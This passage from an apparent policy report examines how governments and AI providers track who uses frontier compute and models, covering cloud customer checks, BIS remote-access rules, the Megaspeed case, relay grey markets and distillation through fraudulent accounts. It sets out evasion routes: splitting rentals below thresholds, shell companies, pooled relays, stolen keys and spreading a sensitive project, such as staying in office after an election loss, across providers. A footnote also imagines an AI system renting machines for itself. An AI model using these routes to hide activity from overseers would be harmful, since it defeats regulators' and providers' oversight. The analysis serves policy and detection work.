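Their scheme would apply above a threshold of total operations, set high enough to leave out customers who aren't building frontier models. Above it, the cloud company would verify the customer, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report any customer that fits a high-risk profile supplied by the government. The Commerce Department would need staff who could run the scheme with the industry and revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Other countries would need similar rules, or customers could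 rent there instead. A footnote considers an AI system that tries to rent machines for itself, and suggests making sure that customers are legitimate legal entities. That check might stop a rogue program, but a shell company could pass it because it is usually a registered legal entity.

Part of this soon became American policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies by 28 January 2024. Commerce published its proposal a day later. It was aimed at foreign customers of American infrastructure services and would have worked as follows:

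1. **Identity.** The cloud company would keep a written programme for identifying customers. It would collect a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers.
2. **Beneficial owners.** It would identify any person who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it.
3. **Foreign resellers.** It would have to make sure that foreign companies reselling its service ran equivalent checks, and stop dealing with those that didn't.
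4. **Large training runs.** It would report to Commerce when a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity. The executive order's initial threshold for such models was 10²⁶ operations.

The proposal is relevant to shell companies because its second step is to ask about the people behind the customer. But the detailed checks would not have applied to a domestic group with domestic owners, so they would have missed the senior insiders Forethought worries about most.

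The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training, although the identity checks also rested on a 2021 order. In June 2026 two members of Congress were still seeking a much weaker version. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, said the bill would give companies the legal clarity to do so, which suggests some fear liability for reporting a customer to the government.

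### Why a training threshold misses inference

A training report notifies the government that somebody may be building a powerful model. A principal who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't need to build one, because Moonshot has already trained it. The principal can rent 32,000 accelerators and run a hundred thousand agents around the clock without making any transaction that the fourth step of the 2024 proposal would have covered.

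Adding inference to the same count wouldn't help much. By a common rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use. K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters per token, so each token takes around 2 × 10¹¹ operations, and 10²⁶ operations would produce some 480 trillion tokens. A hundred thousand agents writing 50 tokens a second each would take about three years to produce that many. They would reach 10²⁶ operations sooner if they also read long documents, but probably still too late for anyone to act on the report.

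A better trigger for inference is the computing capacity a customer has at one time, because this limits how many agents it can run at once. Egan and Heim deliberately left inference out of their paper, mentioning it as a possible future use of compute oversight. Leaving it out was reasonable in 2023, when the main worry was who would train the next dangerous model, but is a poor fit for 2026 because open models can now do long tasks on their own.

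### Ten customers at half the threshold

Suppose a project needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations for training, five times the threshold in the executive order. Ten companies with no visible connection to each other each rent a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁵ operations. This is half the threshold, so no cloud company has anything to report. If the cloud companies learn that all ten customers have the same beneficial owner, they can add up the figures and see that the total is over the threshold.

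A regulator that links three of the ten shell companies has grounds to ask about the rest. Each company accounts for half the threshold, so two together reach it exactly and three come to one and a half times it. Splitting the project into more pieces also gives the principal more companies whose connections it has to hide.

Each shell company's share of the computing would also be large. Half the threshold is about 35 million H100-hours, or $105 million at $3 an hour. A new company with no products or known investors that wants to spend that much should attract the attention of the cloud company's sales department as well as the regulator. The cloud company also has reason to ask where the money comes from, because it needs to know the customer can pay. Splitting is harder to notice when the threshold is lower, because each shell company then looks like an ordinary customer.

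If the ten customers use different cloud companies, no single company can add up their usage. Heim and Egan call this "structuring", the banking term for splitting up deposits to avoid reports. They propose that cloud companies share information about customers who are approaching the threshold. To limit what competitors learn about each other, the companies could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Heim and Egan also propose that Commerce collect totals for each region every six months, so that officials would notice a jump in below-threshold use from, say, China.

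Private set intersection finds only entries that the lists have in common, though, so if the lists contain company names, ten shells with ten different names produce no match. The cloud providers would have to compare beneficial owners, identified by something like a passport number so that two spellings of a name didn't count as two people. They would also need to avoid linking too many companies. An investment fund may own a quarter of each of ten unrelated AI start-ups, and the providers would learn very little about any one project by adding up the computing that all ten use.

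### Documented rentals and what the law allowed

Most of what outsiders know about disguised or indirect rental concerns Chinese access to American chips, because export controls have given journalists and investigators a reason to look. Much of this rental was legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gave an opinion in 2009 that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed that opinion in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley that describes both decisions. An American company could therefore rent a customer in Beijing the use of a restricted chip that it couldn't ship there.

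In August 2024, Reuters found examples of such rentals in Chinese tender documents. Shenzhen University had paid a Chinese intermediary 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for an Amazon cloud account with access to restricted Nvidia chips. Amazon's records might have listed only the intermediary, but the university had published its name in the tender. It had little reason to hide, since renting the chips did not break any American rule.

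The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is much larger. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, traces the company back to 2015, when it had a different name. It became Megaspeed in March 2023 and an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. Late in 2023, its controlling owner transferred the stake to Swiftdata, another Singapore-registered company. In *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Cheong and Liang (2026) count seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets in Megaspeed's 2024 accounts. Reporters who visited the Singapore office in October 2025 saw no sign of activity.

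Reuters later obtained 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Some of the largest transactions involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of an agreement to supply computing power. The price of about $3.5 million a system suggests whole racks rather than single servers.

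These documents give about as good a view of a cloud company's business as an outsider could hope for, but they don't identify the end users of the computing power. They neither establish whether Chinese firms used the machines remotely nor show hardware reaching China. Apex's connection to Alibaba was easy to find, but the contracts can't show what Apex or anyone else did with the chips.

By late November 2026 no authority had found that Megaspeed had broken the rules. The US opened an investigation in 2024, and since February 2025 Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. On 23 November 2026 the US put Megaspeed, Apex, Swiftdata and several subsidiaries on its trade blacklist because of a "significant risk" that they would divert chips to unauthorised users. Such a listing doesn't require proof of a past offence. Megaspeed says its business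 is lawful, and Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Renting out the machines remotely would be different from smuggling them into China, and BIS had long treated remote rental as outside its rules. It is harder to tell whether anyone bought or shipped particular chips unlawfully in order to rent them out. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's recent statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

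*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the only estimate of the total. It says that Chinese users may have remote access to 670,000 H100-equivalents (chips of all kinds, converted into the number of H100s with the same performance). This would add about 60% to the advanced computing power available to China, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources. IAPS takes the figure from another publication, *The Substrate*, words it conditionally ("if China were to remotely access"), and gives no calculation of its own.

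The estimate's order of magnitude is at least plausible. If the 440 systems Megaspeed ordered were standard racks of 72 Blackwell chips, that single order would come to around 70,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the estimate. But the racks may not all have been delivered, and those that were may not be in Chinese use. The estimate also doesn't measure evasion, because it would include companies that rented openly and legally under their own names.

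### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether BIS can control rented computing. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The House and Senate versions differ in how much cloud computing they cover.

The Senate's version, according to IAPS, covers only infrastructure as a service. It applies to foreign persons of concern, who include the governments of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, entities located or based there, and anyone subject to those countries' jurisdiction. IAPS thinks the definition of infrastructure as a service is too narrow. A Chinese company could stay outside the law by training its model on a managed platform instead of renting bare machines. IAPS recommends adding platforms, including machine-learning services on which a customer can "develop, train, fine-tune,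 or operate" a model.

This is a good criticism, and it matters for transparency as well as trade. The Senate's text would give BIS power over the service the cloud company knows least about, but not over one where the company can see individual jobs. The word "operate" in IAPS's proposed wording is also important because it would cover inference.

The House text appears to cover even finished software. IAPS warns that a law this broad could give the executive sweeping power over ordinary software services, but it doesn't rule the idea out. If Congress wants BIS to control access to AI models, IAPS would prefer that Congress say so and set limits, because otherwise officials will use powers Congress designed for something else.

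In June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it could export or transfer two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls meant for military-intelligence users. It applied to any way of sending or taking a model abroad, and IAPS finds it unclear whether that includes a foreign national querying a chatbot while the weights stay on an American server. Anthropic shut down access to the models until 1 July, so it presumably read the letter as covering such use. Under the old opinions on cloud computing, it is doubtful that BIS had the authority to restrict this use, and the House text would in effect grant it.

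The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted on rented computing without waiting for Congress. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that later start serving such customers also need a licence, and those that already did so have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

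"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule is based on computing capacity, and BIS says its concern is "training or running" advanced models. Using capacity makes a large difference, because a customer with 760 H100s working at 40% of top speed would need about ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. If the arms-embargo test applied, the new rule would cover even the smaller version of the hundred-thousand-agent project, whose 3,200 accelerators are about four times the limit.

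The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers. To use this exemption properly, a data centre has to know what its tenant is running. A data centre that rents out bare machines usually doesn't know, so it will probably have to rely on the tenant's word, perhaps with a right to inspect.

Customers may still be able to avoid the limit by splitting their rentals among unconnected operators. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and work as a unified whole, so capacity rented from unconnected operators might not be added together. The rule does require data centres and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership by people in the countries concerned, so an honest data centre should at least ask who owns a Singapore company with no evident business.

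The rule provides limited usage transparency because it gives the government licence applications about only one group of customers. BIS also describes it as a control on chips going to overseas data centres, and a shell company can rent machines in Virginia without anyone exporting a chip. This is one reason the Remote Access Security Act still matters.

The Remote Access Security Act wasn't law by early December 2026, but Congress may be about to act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that there are three bills and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class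 chips to China for at least 18 months. The Remote Access Security Act may be one of the other two.

### Finding the owner of a shell company

KYC for large customers, the linking of split projects and the new BIS rule all depend on finding out who owns a company. The obvious source is an official ownership register, but the United States has largely given up on having one. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to end anonymous American shell companies. It would have made most small companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, which expected more than 30 million to file. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they could leave out any owners who were US persons.

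A Delaware company that rents ten thousand accelerators therefore has no federal ownership filing to check. The original register wouldn't have helped cloud companies much anyway, because Congress kept it from the public and gave access mainly to law enforcement and to banks that had the customer's consent.

Britain, by contrast, has a register of company owners that anyone can search online. For years, though, the registrar accepted almost anything people entered. When the campaign group Global Witness analysed the data in 2018, it found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. Identity checks became compulsory for new filings in November 2025. They should catch false entries like these, but not necessarily nominees, who are adults with genuine passports who lend their names to the actual owners.

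In the European Union, cloud companies would have difficulty getting access to registers of company owners. The Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that opening these registers to the general public interfered too much with the owners' privacy. Banks and other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties kept their access, but cloud companies have no such duties. A KYC law for cloud computing would have to give them access or have a government office do the checking for them.

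Even an accurate register can omit some of a company's owners because of how the law defines ownership. Under a 25% rule like the one in the 2024 proposal, five people who each own 20% all fall below the threshold. The proposal's second test, substantial control, might identify the one who gives the orders, but it depends on someone admitting to that control. When the listed owner is another company, as Swiftdata was for Megaspeed, investigators also have to find out who owns that company, possibly in a different country.

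Banks are a useful alternative source of ownership information, because a shell company that pays a bill usually has an account somewhere. American banks must ask business customers who their beneficial owners are, whether or not the company has filed anything with FinCEN. An investigator can follow the payment from the cloud company to the bank and ask for that record. However, the record depends on what the customer told the bank, and it goes out of date if ownership changes. The rules may also change. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal on how often banks must collect the information and on recording immigration status.

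With Megaspeed, some of the best evidence came from creditors' claims. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies around $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and it took security over some of their assets in case they failed to deliver. Corporate filings in Malaysia recorded its claim on a Megaspeed subsidiary with assets of 8.8 billion ringgit. Such filings can reveal a party that has kept its name off the ownership register, because a creditor that doesn't record its claim may lose its money. A regulator looking for the principal behind a large rental might do well to search them first. They will be less help with a customer that pays monthly and never advances enough money to need collateral.

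## Buying access through resellers and pooled accounts

A principal can use a capable model without any machines of its own by sending requests through somebody else's account with a provider. The provider still runs the model and may store every prompt and response, so this route leaves far more evidence than self-hosting. However, because the account is in someone else's name, the provider can have a complete log of a project filed under the wrong customer.

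### Lawful intermediaries and relays

Most intermediaries are ordinary businesses, like the software vendor in the freight company example. Large cloud companies run marketplaces where customers can use other developers' models and pay for them on their existing cloud bill. Aggregators, or routing services, give a programmer one account and one interface for models from many providers. All these businesses have to bill their customers, so they know at least roughly who those customers are.

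A relay operator gathers many accounts with a provider, puts them behind one server, and gives each paying customer a key (a code that works like a password for software). The relay sends each customer's request through one of the pooled accounts and passes back the answer. Chinese operators call these services "transfer stations". The provider sees only the relay and can't tell who or where the users are (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*).

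| Route to the model | Who knows the customer's identity | Who can store the content | Customer in the provider's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company | The cloud company, and the model's developer if their contract allows | Usually the real customer, if the cloud company runs the model |
| Software built on a model | The vendor | The vendor and the provider | The vendor |
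| Aggregator | The aggregator | The aggregator and the provider | The aggregator |
| Relay | The relay's operator, if anyone | The operator and the provider | An account holder who may not exist |
| Stolen key | Only the thief | The provider | The victim of the theft |

A provider can learn as little about users who come through a lawful aggregator as about those who come through a relay. In a joint advisory on Chinese developers' copying of American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warn of aggregators that automatically obscure data about their users. An aggregator may have good reasons for this, since its customer list is valuable and privacy law discourages it from passing on personal data. But an investigator with a court order can get a customer's name from an aggregator, whereas a relay's operator may be in another country and may never have asked for names. According to *Free tokens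 for sale*, by the login software company Okta, many sellers let customers open an account without giving any personal information.

Relay operators can access the content because they forward it. The latest version of the most common relay software includes user management, per-user billing and prompt auditing. An investigator who seized a server running it might find a log more useful than the provider's, because it matches every request to a paying customer, even if it identifies that customer only by a nickname and a payment.

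Stolen keys distort the provider's records the most, because the thief's requests are logged under the victim's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September report on how people abused its Claude models, describes criminals who took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, a lone activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. The log in such a case accurately records what happened and when, but an investigator who trusted the account name would start by questioning the victim.

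### What investigators found in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The purpose was distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through commercial relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

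Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata (information about a request other than its text). In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own services. Some of the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and, in Moonshot's case, matched it to the public profiles of senior staff. The relays therefore hid these customers from a routine check of the account list but not from an investigation. The staff involved also don't seem to have been very careful.

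In its September report, Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but the totals don't show how much. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and its attributions rest on its own data. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

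The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, also from September, broadly supports this account. It names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic named, and dates the activity to at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also describe a simpler form of pooling, in which companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

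The agencies may have relied on findings that Anthropic had been sharing with the authorities, which makes their advisory weaker confirmation. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

The security company Team Cymru studied the market by scanning the internet for relays and analysing network traffic. It confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days, and its count later passed 80,000. The relays were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. All but 58 of the first 10,867 ran one of two free programs by the same developer. If the scan worked by recognising those programs, it would have missed relays built on anything else.

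Team Cymru also examined a cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, about 13 for each relay. Over eight days in late August, these addresses uploaded around 14 TB and downloaded more than 7 TB. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 GB and downloading about 1.4 GB.

The researchers could not read the prompts or responses, so they couldn't confirm whether the traffic was distillation. The 58-to-1 ratio of uploads to downloads fits automated, large-scale querying, as they suggest. It would also fit ordinary programming work, because a coding agent typically resends the earlier conversation and files with every request and gets back a few lines. The 80,000 servers may belong to fewer businesses, since one operator can run many. The scan is good evidence that the market is large and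 widely dispersed, but it provides almost no evidence of what customers are doing.

### Prices and what the customer really pays

Resellers operate fairly openly. *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published by The Information, cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its about 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other American models. Such resellers advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, according to *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026).

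Resellers charge far less than official prices. 안 (2026), in the Korean column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, puts their prices at 10% of the official rate. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays and found even larger discounts. The median discount was 97.8% at the cheapest relay and 94.1% at the tenth cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Claude credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Lenhard summarises this as $0.13 of usage for every dollar spent, which can't be right. The figure is presumably 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit (425 divided by 3,333), a little under two US cents.

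Resellers can't profit by buying access at the official price and selling it at 3% of that price. Part of the supply comes from stolen cards and keys, and Team Cymru found that account sellers exploit promotional offers. Some sellers also cheat their customers. Okta warns that a customer who pays for a leading model may get a cheaper one, and Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group whose "discounted Claude" was a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers.

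Anthropic reports that relay operators often also make money by saving customers' conversations without their knowledge and selling them to AI developers. The Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors and used them to train its models. MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company with no visible connection to it. Anthropic thinks this relay exists to collect transcripts because it offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

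Somebody who buys relay access from a stranger at 3% of the official price, and lets the stranger read everything, probably wants cheap access to a product that isn't sold in China. Hiding from a regulator would be a poor reason to choose such a service. But the many ordinary customers help conceal the few who do want to hide, because all their requests leave through the same pooled accounts. *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American research organisation MITRE, says this mix of traffic can make malicious activity hard to pick out.

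### Users who did not know they were using Claude

People who buy from a relay know they are using an intermediary, but Anthropic alleges in its September report that some Chinese developers made their own users relay customers without telling them.

The largest case it describes involves Moonshot, Kimi's developer. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. These users asked Kimi a question and got Claude's answer under Kimi's name. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with selected users who reached its models through outside programming tools. Xiaomi instead answered users with its own model, then replayed their saved conversations to Claude to produce training data.

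Many of the conversations that reached Claude this way contained names, email addresses and company data. An engineer at a major Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and working passwords from several companies. A user whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked Claude to analyse that person's behaviour. DeepSeek's relayed traffic included working credentials for a Russian government database.

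If the account is correct, up to three parties held these users' data: the developer they had chosen, the operator of the relay network, and an American company. The users probably knew of only the first. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own end of the connection, and it acknowledges that it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers.

An auditor who asked Moonshot's business customers which provider held their prompts would also be misled. The customers would honestly name Moonshot, as their contracts and privacy notices do, without knowing that Anthropic's logs held a second copy under invented names. A customer who downloads Kimi and runs it privately avoids this problem, which gives ordinary businesses another reason to prefer self-hosting.

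Anthropic could guess at the military user's affiliation from the uploaded material alone, even though the account was fake and the user hadn't chosen Claude. Someone who picked a Chinese service to stay out of American records would still have ended up in them.

### Checking accounts, owners and resellers

**Identity verification** is the obvious response to false accounts. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when its systems detect signs of resale or access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. In February it also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the sign-up routes that fraudsters exploited most.

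Anthropic does not say how many accounts fail these checks or how many of their owners come back. In one discouraging case from the September report, the company banned the accounts behind a platform in May 2026. The platform supplied AI models to life-science researchers in regions Anthropic does not serve. Its operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

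*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes the market that supplies those identities, including businesses that provide phone numbers for sign-up checks, brokers who create fake credentials, and people who are exploited for their biometric data. Even a successful check can fail to identify who is using the model. If a real person in Singapore passes the check and then adds the account to a pool, the provider has a verified name that belongs to none of the users. The same problem arises when someone steals a key from a legitimate owner who has already passed the check.

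Verification probably does raise relay operators' costs, and their prices might show by how much, since discounts should shrink if accounts become harder to get. 안's 10% in October is higher than the 2% to 6% that Lenhard's ten cheapest relays charged in June, but the two figures aren't comparable because 안's is a headline number for the whole trade and Lenhard's covers only the cheapest sellers. A regulator could track the same relays' prices over time at very little expense.

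**Bans based on ownership** apply wherever the account holder is. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad as well as customers in China. This stops a subsidiary that signs up under its own name, but not MiniMax's shell company, whose parent Anthropic had to investigate to discover. Gaps in ownership registers also make these bans harder to enforce, as they do for cloud companies.

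Such bans also make usage less transparent. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company that could lawfully buy access would appear in the provider's log under its real name. Once the provider bans it, it either stops using the service or continues under a false name. Regional bans have created much of the demand for relays, which hide everyone who uses them. The US government and the providers may reasonably decide that keeping advanced models from Chinese companies is worth the loss of transparency, but a regulator interested mainly in knowing who uses AI would have some reason to prefer registered access with conditions.

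**Contract terms that bind resellers** are more likely to work with lawful intermediaries. A provider can require an authorised reseller to verify its customers, forbid further resale without permission, keep records for a set period and submit to audits. The 2024 American proposal for cloud companies would have imposed a similar duty on their foreign resellers.

The most useful term might require the reseller to give each customer a random code, attach it to all of that customer's requests, and keep the list that links codes to names. The provider could then see that a pattern of requests came from one customer without learning who it was, and an authority could ask the reseller for the name. This would address a common commercial objection to sharing, which is that it exposes the reseller's customer list to its supplier. A dishonest reseller could give one customer many codes, so the provider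 or an outside auditor would need to check samples.

Contracts could help in cases like that of the life-science platform, whose users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention even after Anthropic banned the operator's accounts. Unlike a relay, those partners presumably had a business relationship they wanted to keep. But there is no evidence that reseller duties reduce hidden use, and a relay that already breaks the provider's terms has no reason to respect an extra clause.

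### Following patterns and money

**Usage-pattern detection** has the best record so far, having produced most of the findings above. Anthropic looks for coordinated behaviour across accounts and for thousands of prompts that share the same narrow structure. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious traffic to an organisation and act against the whole group of accounts, because new accounts would replace any it banned one by one.

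When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in these pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even when an account is correctly matched to one company, some of its requests may have come from another.

The agencies' advisory recommends watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately run at the maximum, and volumes typical of a large enterprise. How well this works depends on how thinly the operator spreads the traffic:

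| Accused company | Traffic | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million exchanges on the peak day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests in 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

Alibaba's accounts averaged about 860 requests a day, enough to stand out on a personal subscription, while Moonshot's averaged about six, which would not. These averages are rough, and the accounts may have carried other traffic, but they show that a limit on each account's volume would have caught Alibaba and missed Moonshot. To find Moonshot's accounts, a provider has to notice what thousands of low-volume accounts have in common, such as an address, a payment card or a style of request. It also has to avoid mistaking a legitimate software vendor for a relay, because a vendor with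 ten thousand customers sends a similar mixture of unrelated requests through one key.

The agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the copied data is worth less. This might discourage copying but wouldn't identify anyone, and a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. Their third recommendation, sharing signals between providers, matters most when a customer uses several providers.

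**Payment tracing** can work at both ends of a relay, because the operator has to pay the provider and customers have to pay the operator. Shared payment methods were one of the clues that linked the DeepSeek accounts in February. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, digital tokens that track an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Stablecoin transfers usually appear on a public ledger, and an exchange that turns the tokens into cash may have checked the owner's identity. WeChat and Alipay also hold good identity records, but both are Chinese, so American or European investigators can't count on getting those records.

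Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose above normal levels in the days after American companies released new models. It suggests that the buyers wanted quick access to new capabilities, but says it can't confirm the cause from its data. New models generally attract new customers, so the rise could come from a distillation campaign or from curious programmers. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has an interest in stressing cryptocurrency's role. Its survey counts the services that accept cryptocurrency but doesn't establish what share of the money they receive is paid in it.

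Sanctions would make it riskier to run or supply a relay. Feldman argues that Washington already has the tools to go after resellers. The Information reports in *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* that by late November, the US government and American AI companies were both clamping down on the methods Chinese developers had relied on. There is no good evidence yet that the crackdown has reduced the number of relays or raised their prices.

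A blacklist works best on a business that needs something it can't easily replace, as Megaspeed needed Nvidia's chips. A relay operator needs a rented server and a supply of accounts, so it could reopen under another name soon after being listed. Pressure on hosting companies might be more effective, since some relays run on American servers, but the authorities would have to deal with hundreds of networks. The legal basis for action also depends on what the reseller does. Feldman calls the resale of models to China illegal, and using stolen cards or keys is clearly illegal. Reselling an honestly purchased account may only break the provider's terms, and the November rule from BIS is about remote access to chips and servers.

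### From copied models to political and military projects

Most of this evidence is about customers who wanted a product that wasn't sold in their country, or companies that wanted to copy a model. It shows that people can send millions of requests through thousands of accounts under false names, but not that anyone has hidden a seizure of power or a weapons programme this way.

Anthropic began investigating a life-science platform after Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute that would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily. The platform served dozens of researchers, some with links to military institutions, and its developers used grey-market resellers for part of their own work. In another case, a relay served more than a dozen unrelated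 customers. One spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

The activist with the stolen keys had a political purpose, targeting 42 European political parties, media organisations and think tanks and getting inside at least 14. Because this was one person's campaign against such targets, it is weak evidence about whether a government or a large organisation could conceal a long project. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that military researchers used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan. That is evidence of military demand, but it would be evidence about resellers only if the researchers had reached Claude through one.

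These cases were all discovered, so they don't include any principal who hid successfully. Content revealed several of them. The grant application identified the military institute. Operators in Iran, who registered with foreign phone numbers because Anthropic blocks access from there, repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. A more disciplined principal would leave such details out. It could also avoid the repetitive prompts that make distillation conspicuous, because planning a political project involves many different tasks.

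Larger projects are harder to hide here, as they are on private hardware. The hundred thousand agents in the earlier example, each writing 50 tokens a second, would produce about 430 billion tokens a day. Anthropic noticed Alibaba's campaign, which would have produced only 30 billion tokens on its peak day even if every exchange had run to 10,000. A project of a few dozen agents would be far easier to hide among a relay's other customers. However, the relay's operator can read the project's full plans, may sell them and might be running a cheaper model than advertised. A principal with money and real secrets would therefore have strong reasons to build its own relay or buy its own machines.

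## Spreading a project over many accounts and providers

A principal with ordinary accounts at reputable providers can still hide a project by giving each provider only part of it. Each provider's log is then accurate, and some may show the principal's real name, but none contains the whole project.

### Harmless parts of a sensitive whole

Suppose a group of ministers has lost an election and wants to stay in office. One aide asks a chatbot about the deadline for contesting the result. Another uses a different provider's model to sort a list of army officers by posting and career history. A third drafts a televised speech, and a fourth plans road transport for two thousand people. Law students, journalists, speechwriters and event organisers ask for the same things every day, and the requests are alarming here only because the same people are making all of them at once.

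What an outsider can learn depends on how much of the record is in one place:

| Level | What the record shows | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A question about election deadlines | A law student |
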